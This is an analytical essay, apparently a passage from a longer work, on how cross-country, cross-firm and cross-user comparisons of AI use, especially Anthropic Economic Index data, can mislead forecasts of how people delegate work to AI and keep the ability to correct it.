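Scholars treated countries as stages of one history long before ecologists did the same with dunes. The sociologist Arland Thornton named the practice in his 2005 book, *Reading History Sideways*. From the eighteenth century on, European writers ranked living societies by how developed they seemed, put north-western Europe at the top, and treated the rest as a record of its past. Many of the other societies had large households and early marriage, so the writers concluded that north-western Europeans had once lived that way too. In the twentieth century, historians found from parish registers and old household lists that small households and late marriage had been common in north-western Europe for centuries.

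As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing usually rises and then falls. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2016) found that the share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was about $14,000 in 1990 prices. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700, and at a lower share of workers. Someone using Britain's history to forecast India's would have expected decades more of industrial growth. Rodrik suggests that this happened because late starters faced competition from countries that already had factories. Asian exporters largely escaped the pattern.

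*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared how income relates to democracy across countries and within them. It scored democracy from 0 to 1 every five years from 1960 to 2000. Among countries with the same earlier score, one log point more income (about 2.7 times as much) went with a score 0.072 higher five years later. When each country was allowed its own fixed level of democracy, the figure fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. Although richer countries were more democratic, countries did not become noticeably more democratic as they grew richer. The within-country estimate is imprecise, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08 at two standard errors either side. Five-year steps could also miss a slow effect, as short records did with the pines.

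Technologies also reach countries at very different dates. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research by Comin and Hobijn that found adoption lags varied by decades even among advanced economies. The same level of adoption also doesn't guarantee the same pattern of use. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compared AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when it was about as widespread. The typical gap in use between people with high and low education was roughly half as large for AI. AI's later arrival alone doesn't seem to explain this, since internet banking also came after the internet and showed no such reduction.

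### An index that cannot rise everywhere

The most detailed public data on AI use by country come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations from one week in August 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each country they calculated the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

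index = share of all Claude use / share of the working-age population

The United States had 21.6% of the use and about 6% of the population, an index of 3.62. Israel had the highest index at 7.00, followed by Singapore at 4.57, while India had 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use.

The index measures a country's use of Claude relative to other countries, so it doesn't show what stage the country has reached. If every country used Claude three times as much next year, each country's share of use, and therefore its index, would stay the same. The average index, weighted by working-age population, is always 1, so the world as a whole can't reach Singapore's index, although a single country such as Nigeria can reach Singapore's level of use.

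The ranking of countries also depends on which AI product is measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives adoption rates based largely on data from Windows users. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but fewer than one in ten do in many poorer economies. The Emirates share the lead on this measure but were not among the top 20 countries on Claude's index.

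To describe how people use Claude, Appel and colleagues sort conversations into five types and group them under two headings:

- Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user reports results back as the work proceeds.
- Augmentation covers learning, working through a task together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

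Directive use is the closest of these to delegation, but it doesn't always involve handing over a decision. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of asking for a paragraph in French. The user hands over the whole task, but Claude has little to decide.

### Countries that use Claude more automate less

How much a country automates depends partly on whether its users mostly write code or essays, so Appel and colleagues first controlled for each country's mix of tasks. Automation was then 3.112 percentage points lower for each additional point on the index, and this relation accounted for 39% of the remaining variation between countries. With the same mix of tasks, a country at 4 on the index would have an automation share about 9 percentage points lower than a country at 1.

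(Anthropic's web summary describes the slope as 1% more use going with roughly 3% less automation. The chart in the full report uses index points and percentage points, which makes the relation far weaker. From an index of 2, a 1% increase is 0.02 points and goes with a fall of only 0.06 percentage points.)

Appel and colleagues had country data from only a single week, so they did not observe any country changing over time. Yet they write that as use per person increases, "countries shift from automation-focused to augmentation-focused usage", which looks reassuring to someone worried about delegation. They did say that they could only speculate about the cause and that more research was needed.

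Even if the slope did describe a country's future, a lower share of automation would not necessarily mean less automation. Suppose one country automates 55% of its conversations, and another, with four times as many conversations per person, automates 46%. The second country has about 3.3 times as many automated conversations per person. If the danger depends on the total amount people hand over to AI, the second country is more exposed despite its lower share.

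The slope may also reflect who the users are. In countries where few people use Claude, those who do tend to be early adopters with technical work, while countries with high use include many more casual users. The slope would then compare programmers in one place with the general public in another. The work itself may also differ between countries. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and found that those in high-income countries estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do to be about 10 percentage points lower than users elsewhere did.

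If AI use moved places along a common path, the relations seen across countries should also appear across the states of one country. The table compares the two sets of relations, using Appel and colleagues' figures for income and Anthropic's November 2025 data for the rest.

| Relation | Across countries | Across US states |
|---|---|---|
| Income and use | 1% more income, 0.7% more use | 1% more income, 1.8% more use |
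| Use and automation | Negative | Not significant |
| Use and share of work conversations | Not positive | Positive |
| Education level of users' prompts and success of tasks | Negative | Positive, but not significant after controls |

There are only about 50 states and they differ less than countries do, so the lack of a relation among them is weak evidence. The change of sign in the last row is more troubling. Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks and so fail more often. Whatever the reason, a forecaster has to decide whether Ohio resembles an earlier California or an earlier Singapore, and the two choices can give opposite forecasts.

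### A trend that pools all users

Over time, use of Claude.ai first moved in the opposite direction from the one the country comparison suggested.

| Data from | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Directive use rose by 12 points in about eight months while Claude was spreading quickly, then fell by 7 points in three months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation edged up again in February 2026.

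The trend pools all users everywhere, so it doesn't prove that, as with the typists, the relation within countries is the reverse of the relation between them. Suppose that country A automates 40% of its conversations and country B 60%, and that A accounts for 80% of all conversations. The pooled share is 44%. Later, automation falls by 2 points in both countries, to 38% and 58%, but B now accounts for 60% of conversations, so the pooled share rises to 50%.

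Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether something like this happened between January and August 2025, because the company's first published figures by country cover August. Appel and colleagues checked the mix of tasks and found that directive use had risen across many kinds of work. They still list changes in the user base as a possible cause of the rise, alongside better models and growing trust.

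Anthropic had also changed the product before the November drop, adding file creation, persistent memory and customizable workflows. It suggests that these features encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over. In February, a surge of sign-ups brought in casual users. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

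Meanwhile, coding was moving out of the chat service altogether. Developers increasingly reached Claude through the company's programming interface, where 77% of use was automated in August 2025, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Automation on Claude.ai can therefore fall because the people who delegate most have gone elsewhere. (The share on the programming interface also dropped sharply in February, so the combined effect isn't obvious.)

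The classifier changed too, because Anthropic uses Claude to classify the conversations and has used a newer model for each report. When Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with the previous model, they got 45% automation instead of 49%. This 4-point difference is as large as the fall in automation from August to November. Anthropic describes such differences as modest, and the change of model probably doesn't explain all of the 7-point fall in directive use. But an analyst looking for a gradual loss of control would need to detect changes about as large as those caused by switching models.

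By June 2026, the old series no longer covered enough of what people did with Claude, because more and more sessions were long tasks in Claude Code, a programming tool, or Cowork, a product for other kinds of work. Anthropic switched from week-long samples to continuous ones and began to combine Cowork with chat. The new figures may describe delegation better, but they can't simply be added to the table.

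### Whether a within-country slope is possible

The released data allow a direct test. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for August 2025 describes figures by country, including the automation share, and its *Data Documentation* (2026) describes a similar breakdown for November. A copy of the February 2026 data, posted with a link to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, gives the number and share of directive conversations in each country. Anyone can therefore compare changes in a country's automation with changes in its index across the three observations. Anthropic's reports repeat the comparison between countries but do not present this comparison within countries.

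This is the within-unit regression from the three-firm example. Those firms all changed by the same amount, but countries changed by different amounts, so the regression could also separate out a new product or classifier that affected every country equally.

The difficulty is precision. Conversations from a country with 200 in the sample give its automation share a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the change between two dates one of about 5. Suppose that 100 such countries are available and that their indexes changed by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The within-country slope would have a standard error of

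5 / (0.2 × √100) = 2.5

Even if the true slope were −3.1, the same as between countries, this test would usually fail to detect it. With 1,000 conversations per country, the standard error would fall to about 1.1, which is enough to detect a slope of that size but not to estimate it precisely. Estimates for small countries are much less precise. Andorra's entry for February, for example, is based on 15 directive conversations.

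Random errors in the index also pull the estimated slope towards zero, because they look like real changes in use. The index did not move much between August and November, which makes it harder to learn from changes in it. Anthropic found that use was about as unevenly spread across countries in both months.

A country's position in the index also depends on how much other countries use AI, so it is the wrong measure for studying what happens as people use more AI. A country whose use doubles while the world's use triples would fall in the index. An analyst would need the number of conversations per person at each date, but every released sample contains one million conversations, regardless of the actual total. Without the totals, the test can show only whether countries whose use grew faster than others' also automated relatively more or less.

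All three observations span about six months. Countries that pass new laws or retrain their workers will barely have started in that time, so the slope would capture only fast responses. It would also miss the rise in directive use during early 2025, the change that most needs explaining.

### How much work each country could delegate

Countries can also be compared by what their workers could hand over to AI, whether or not they do. In October, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) published such a measure, the Agent Delegability Index, in *The Delegation Divide*. Two language models rated 18,796 work task descriptions from a US government database. A task counts as delegable if an AI agent could carry out substantial parts of it from a stated goal, even if a person still has to do one step or check the result.

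They then gave each occupation the share of its tasks that are delegable, and averaged these shares over each country's workforce:

country's index = sum of (occupation's share of workers × occupation's delegable share)

The result is 22.5% in low-income countries, 28.3% in lower-middle-income, 35.0% in upper-middle-income and 48.7% in high-income ones. Across 146 countries, the index rises by 7.23 percentage points per log point of income, or about 5 points for each doubling. Only 1.1% of work in low-income countries and 3.7% in high-income ones can be handed over completely.

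Each occupation has the same score in every country, so the slope comes almost entirely from differences in which jobs people do. Skilled agricultural workers score 17.4% and professionals 69.9%. In a hypothetical country with only these two occupations, where 80% of workers farm, the index would be 27.9%. Moving along the slope to 48.9% would require 40% of the workforce to switch from farming to professional jobs, which would normally take decades.

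The index assumes the agents available in October 2026, and the employment data are a single recent observation for each country, with 2024 as the median year. If a country's income grows by 5% a year, it takes about 14 years to double, for a predicted gain of 5 points, and the AI would be different by then. Better agents could raise every occupation's score by more than 5 points within a year or two, and the slope would not show it.

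The choice of model that rates the tasks already matters more. One put the delegable share of the world's work at 35.3% and the other at 51.4%. The gap of 16 points is as large as the difference that the slope implies between two countries when one is nine times as rich. (The published index takes the lower rating whenever the models disagree. Human raters who scored 300 of the tasks were somewhat more generous, but broadly agreed.)

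Using US task descriptions for every country may hide differences in how people work. For example, less of a clerk's work can be automated when records are kept on paper rather than in a database. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge each of 18,797 tasks separately for 124 economies. They asked whether any current technology, AI or not, could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the labour. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the judgements changed from yes under US conditions to no under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies.

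A single scale from least to most automated would hide differences between countries in the kind of automation and how it relates to income. Garg and colleagues found that simple rule-based systems account for over half of what could be automated in low-income countries, but about a quarter in high-income ones. AI plays a material part in roughly 35% of what could be automated at the low end of the income range and over 70% at the high end. The share of tasks open to automation was highest in China, at 61.6%, although many countries are richer.

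These local judgements also come from a language model. Adding them to fixed scores and measures of readiness still improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 countries that were not used to fit the prediction model. This spatial validation supports the claim that local conditions matter, but it does not show that a country will follow the others as its own conditions change.

Neither measure records actual delegation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe theirs as an upper limit, and note that a firm may keep a worker because an agent costs too much or because nobody will take responsibility for its mistakes. Their index correlates strongly with Claude use (0.86 across 101 countries), but they warn that this may be partly circular, because the models that did the rating come from the company that makes Claude. The danger lies in whether people can still correct what they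 have delegated, which the correlation doesn't measure.

### A forecast that changed within ten weeks

Anthropic did make one forecast from repeated observations of the same places. Between August and November 2025, US states with low use gained on those with high use. Anthropic modelled each state's index as moving towards 1:

ln(index now) = β · ln(index three months ago)

A simple regression gave a β of about 0.77. At that value, a state at 2 falls to 1.71 after one quarter, and 90% of the gap (on the logarithmic scale) closes in about 2.2 years. In January 2026, Anthropic forecast that use per person would be about equal across the states in 2 to 5 years. It estimated that important technologies of the twentieth century had a β of about 0.99, at which closing 90% of the gap would take 57 years.

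The higher end of the forecast came from allowing for noise. A state whose index happens to be too high in one sample will usually look lower in the next, even if nothing has changed. If random error added 30% to the true variance between states, the regression would give a β of 0.77 without any convergence. Anthropic therefore predicted each state's starting index from the kinds of jobs people have there, which should be unrelated to sampling errors. This raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89. Some convergence was probably real, because inequality between states also fell, which noise of a constant size would not cause.

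Ten weeks after the forecast, with one more wave of data, Anthropic revised it to 5 to 9 years. The most optimistic date in the new range was about the same as the most pessimistic in the old one. States were still converging, but more slowly.

The revision came from a small change in β. Closing 90% of the gap takes 4.9 years if β is 0.89 and 9.3 years if it is 0.94. When a process is slow relative to the length of the record, a small error in its measured speed causes a large error in the predicted date. Anthropic had said its estimate was uncertain and based on three months of data. It deserves some credit for publishing the forecast and then correcting it, which required repeated measurements.

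Unlike the gap between states, the gap between countries widened slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person went from 45% to 48% of population-adjusted use between the same two reports. An analyst who had used the trend among states to predict the trend among countries would have forecast the wrong direction.

### Followers and leaders

Francis Galton raised a related objection in the 1880s, when an anthropologist presented a comparison of customs across hundreds of societies. Galton pointed out that some of those societies might have copied their customs from each other, in which case they were not separate pieces of evidence. Comparisons of countries that use AI have the same problem, because those countries buy it from a few companies, often get a new model on the same day, and watch what happens elsewhere.

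The loss of information can be large. If the errors in 100 countries' figures have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, their average is only about as precise as an average over

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent countries. A shock that moves every country equally does cancel out when the analyst compares them on one date. But then the comparison contains no information about how countries respond to such shocks, and a forecast needs that.

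Followers also start with better technology than the leaders had. A country that reaches Singapore's 2025 level of use in 2030 will be using 2030 models, and may skip steps that Singapore went through. A similar pattern is already visible between products. Anthropic found that a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. People who start with the newer tools may never learn to work through a draft with the AI, just as the oldest forests at Glacier Bay never had an alder stage.

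Countries that adopt late could fare worse than the leaders' record suggests. The leaders spent a few years with weak systems that made frequent, obvious mistakes, so their institutions could learn to catch those mistakes. A late adopter might delegate the same share of decisions to a system whose mistakes are rarer and harder to spot, without having built the habit of checking. It might just as well do better, by buying auditing tools that the leaders had to invent. Cross-sectional data can't distinguish these cases because no country has yet adopted late.

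Followers also react to what leaders do. A government that sees a neighbour lose control of an automated benefits system may require human review before its own agencies buy one. That reaction makes a disaster among the followers less likely, whereas a forecast based on treating countries as stages would predict a repeat. If the neighbour's economy grows faster instead, the same government may feel it has to drop the review to keep up. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it could push followers along the path faster than the leaders went.

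A published warning can change how countries at earlier stages of delegation behave. Suppose an analyst shows that the countries that delegate most are slowest to correct their AI systems, and officials elsewhere respond by limiting delegation. If correction there never slows as predicted, later researchers could mistake a useful warning for a false one unless someone had recorded which countries acted on it and when.

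## Firms and users at different stages of AI delegation

A country's figures combine people who signed up last week with people who have used AI for years. In March 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Claude conversations from one week in February that compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

The longer-standing users made fewer directive requests and more often refined their work with Claude. They also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, according to Claude's rating of each conversation. If time since signing up marks a user's stage of delegation, people seem to delegate less and get better results as they gain experience. Anthropic had earlier suspected that experienced users would automate more.

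### Three explanations for a five-point gap

Long-time users may have learned from practice. They may also have been more skilled from the start, since early adopters tended to be technical. Or users who did badly may have quit and so be missing from the sample, which contains only people who still use Claude.

Quitting could produce the whole gap without anyone learning. Suppose that 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%. Six months later, 45 of the first half remain, but only 15 of the second. The average among those who remain is

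(45 × 80% + 15 × 60%) / 60 = 75%

while newcomers who resemble the original 100 still average 70%.

Anthropic then compared users doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company. This reduced the gap to about 3 points, so part of it came from the choice of tasks. Adding controls for the model, the type of use and the country raised it to about 4 points. These comparisons rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that early adopters bring easier tasks. They don't account for differences in skill between people doing the same task, or for users who quit. They may also remove some of the effect of real learning, because choosing suitable tasks is part of learning to use AI.

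An analyst would need records that start with each user's first conversation to separate these explanations. The records would have to cover people who joined in different months, including those who later left. Comparing early records would show whether people who quit had done worse than those who stayed. Later records would show whether those who stayed improved, although better models could have helped them. Running the same saved requests through each new model would give a rough estimate of the models' effect.

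### Following people from their first conversations

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had most of these records for another product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, they studied 11,905 of its users between April and September 2024. To start near each person's first conversation, they excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

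Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes within users, and were already present when the frequent users started.

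Comparing users by time since joining could have been badly misleading here. Suppose that each person's messages become 8% more complex in six months, but people who join six months later start with messages 24% more complex than the earlier group's first messages. By then, the earlier group's messages are at 1.08 times their original complexity and the newcomers' are at 1.24 times that level. The experienced users' messages are therefore about 13% simpler than the newcomers', although every experienced user's messages have become more complex. On Claude, where newcomers were becoming more casual, the same comparison would make experience look more useful than it is.

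Hicke and Tomlinson's results make it less likely that learning explains all of the 5 points, but they don't prove that Claude's users learned nothing. Bing Copilot users mostly looked up facts, and the ratings of task completion were unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. Hicke and Tomlinson also note that people may have changed in opposite directions, which an average would hide.

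*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports similarly persistent habits in how people practise an elite skill. Newer cohorts practised in a style that the study associates with prompting an AI, but 1,712 people who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release did not, on the whole, move towards that style.

### Whether experienced users still intervene

Success rates don't show whether people can stop or correct an AI system. Usage of the programming tool Claude Code is more direct evidence because users can approve its actions one at a time or let it run. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

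Experienced users delegate less in the chat service by one measure, but more in the programming tool by another. Both results compare different users at different stages, so differences in initial skill or in who quit could explain either one.

Users who interrupt more often don't necessarily catch a larger share of mistakes. If Claude made a serious mistake in 10% of new users' steps and every interruption caught one, new users would catch half of them by interrupting 5% of steps. If experienced users set harder tasks and Claude made serious mistakes in 30% of their steps, they would catch fewer than a third by interrupting 9%.

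Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring correction. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

Another classifier rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert to about twelve. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices still reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Expertise can therefore bias a survey as good engineers did in the earlier examples, because people who have it delegate more per instruction and recover better from errors. (Part of the relation may be circular,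 because the expertise rating takes into account whether the user corrects Claude.)

The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two sessions each, so they reveal little about how one person's ability to recover changes.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, tracked how closely customer service agents followed an AI assistant's suggestions. Agents who had lower customer ratings and longer chats before they received the assistant used it more. Comparing heavy and light users would therefore make the assistant look less helpful than it was, whereas in programming, expertise can bias the comparison in the other direction. Use rose during the experiment, which is consistent with growing familiarity, but adherence alone doesn't show whether agents rejected the suggestions that were wrong.

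### American factories before and after adopting AI

The best evidence on firms predates chatbots. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about technologies such as machine vision and AI-controlled robots. Their 2021 data cover about 28,500 plants. They combined the answers into an index of AI use and related it to value added, which is roughly a plant's sales minus what it pays for materials and services.

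They also compared each of about 55,000 firms in 2012 with the same firm in 2017, assuming that essentially none used AI in 2012. Firms had adopted AI to different degrees by 2017, so this comparison avoids the problem in the three-firm example, where every firm changed by the same amount. The table shows the difference in value added that goes with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Difference in value added |
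|---|---|
| Between plants, allowing only for other data analysis tools | +10% |
| Also allowing for computers and cloud services | +8% |
| Also allowing for size, industry, energy use and membership of a larger firm | +0.6%, not significant |
| Also allowing for management, skills, age, capital and other traits | −1.3% |
| Within firms, 2012 to 2017 | −1.9% |

Most of the advantage disappears once the comparison controls for size, industry and similar traits. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger plants and plants with more structured production management are more likely to use AI. An analyst who used the raw comparison to predict change over time would expect a typical plant to gain 10% by moving up the scale, but firms that moved up lost about 2%.

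AI may not have caused all of the loss. Plants that used more AI in 2021 had, if anything, been slightly less productive in 2019, so some may have adopted it because they were struggling. Comparing a firm with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent weakness, but not of a decline that had already begun.

McElheran and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by using an instrument, a factor that affects AI use but should not otherwise affect performance. Their instrument was whether a plant's manager cited a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. With it, the estimated loss in productivity was about 44%. They caution that this estimate applies to the plants whose adoption depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample, and should not be taken as typical.

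### The firms that survived

Early adopters then grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 0.8 points more growth in employment and 0.5 points more in sales. McElheran and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve, in which performance dips while firms rearrange their work and rises later.

The recovery was incomplete by 2021. Sales had fallen by about 2.6% in the earlier within-firm comparison. If the two estimates can be combined, the extra growth would make up less than a fifth of that loss.

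The growth figures also cover only firms that lasted until 2021. Suppose ten firms with equal sales adopt AI, and eight increase their sales by 5% while two close. Sales rise by 5% among the survivors but fall by 16% across the whole group. The estimate of the dip also leaves out firms that closed, because it compares only firms that existed in both 2012 and 2017. If AI contributed to some closures, the true loss could be larger than 1.9%.

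Nor did all firms follow one path. For the change from 2012 to 2017, the estimated effect on the logarithm of value added was

0.0790 − 0.0307 × ln(firm's age)

which is zero at an age of about 13 years. Younger firms gained on average and older ones lost, so a successful start-up is a poor guide to what an old manufacturer should expect.

The result closest to error correction concerns management. In many factories, workers regularly review performance figures and know their production targets, which helps them notice problems. McElheran and colleagues conclude that AI led plants at least 25 years old to drop such practices. However, they inferred this by comparing plants in the 2021 data using their instrument, not by observing the same plants before and after adopting AI.

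The published estimates also measure how the effect at older plants differs from the effect at younger ones. For structured management as a whole, the difference is −0.83 standard deviations and the estimated effect at younger plants is +0.12, so the effect at older plants is −0.71. For awareness of targets, the difference is −0.29 and the estimated effect at younger plants is +0.25, so the effect at older plants is only −0.04. The evidence that older plants lost structured management is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their workers became less aware of targets.

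### Newer panels of firms

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, followed organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, week by week. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organizations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so they accounted for about half of the total growth.

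In early 2026, use accelerated at the same time in every cohort of organizations, no matter when they had joined. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly, since a normal stage of adoption would have reached each cohort at a different date. A single survey could not have shown this period effect, but repeated observations can reveal one as a bend in the trend.

The sample has the usual selection and attrition problems. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Organizations remain in the data only while their workspace is active, so those that cancel drop out.

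*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large US companies with themselves over time and with other companies in the same sector and year. This removes lasting differences between companies and shocks that hit a whole sector. According to the study, it does not remove changes specific to one company. For example, a new chief executive might buy AI and tighten quality control in the same year, and the effects of both would appear to come from AI.

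These panels record adoption, amounts of use, productivity and finances, but not how often people override AI, how quickly they correct its errors or how well they could work without it. In an Anthropic survey launched in April 2026, 68% of about 9,700 Claude users said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as others. But people can feel that they are learning while their ability to work unaided declines, and Anthropic says its data do not rule that out.

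### Why a late adopter is a poor copy of an early one

Firms that adopt AI late, like countries that do, start with more capable models. In the Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while the estimated value of the average task rose 27%. Better models are a likely reason, although the users and their work also changed. A firm that started in April would get less practice fixing broken code than the October figures suggest.

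Late adopters can also buy products that early adopters had to build themselves. McElheran and colleagues attribute much of the early loss to rearranging production, which left factories with more unfinished goods and led them to buy more robots. A ready-made product might reduce this loss for a late adopter, or it might fit an old factory badly. Analysts often can't check which happened, because firm-level data may not record how a firm obtained its AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) notes that studies of German firms and of US firms' AI investment lack this information, as well as separate results for different types of AI.

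By the time later firms adopt AI, their competitors will have changed too. Suppose ten firms have 100 customers each, and the first to adopt AI wins 2 customers from each of the others, leaving it with 118 and them with 98. If the rest then adopt AI and win their customers back, all ten return to 100. A comparison after the first adoption shows an advantage of 20 customers, but the last firm to adopt gains only the 2 it had lost.

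### The product can change delegation by itself

In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat service and Cowork. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared.

About two thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating the same tasks further, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. Claude Code used Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used the less capable Sonnet.

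People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the gap between products doesn't isolate the effect of switching on one person. Anthropic linked up to 20 sessions per survey respondent across its products, so it might be able to compare the same people in each.

If switching accounts for the two thirds, a firm that moved half of its work from chat to Claude Code without changing its tasks would raise its average delegation score by about 0.12 points. If growing trust in AI would otherwise raise the score by 0.05 points a year, an analyst who measured only delegation would mistake the switch for about two and a half years of gradual change.
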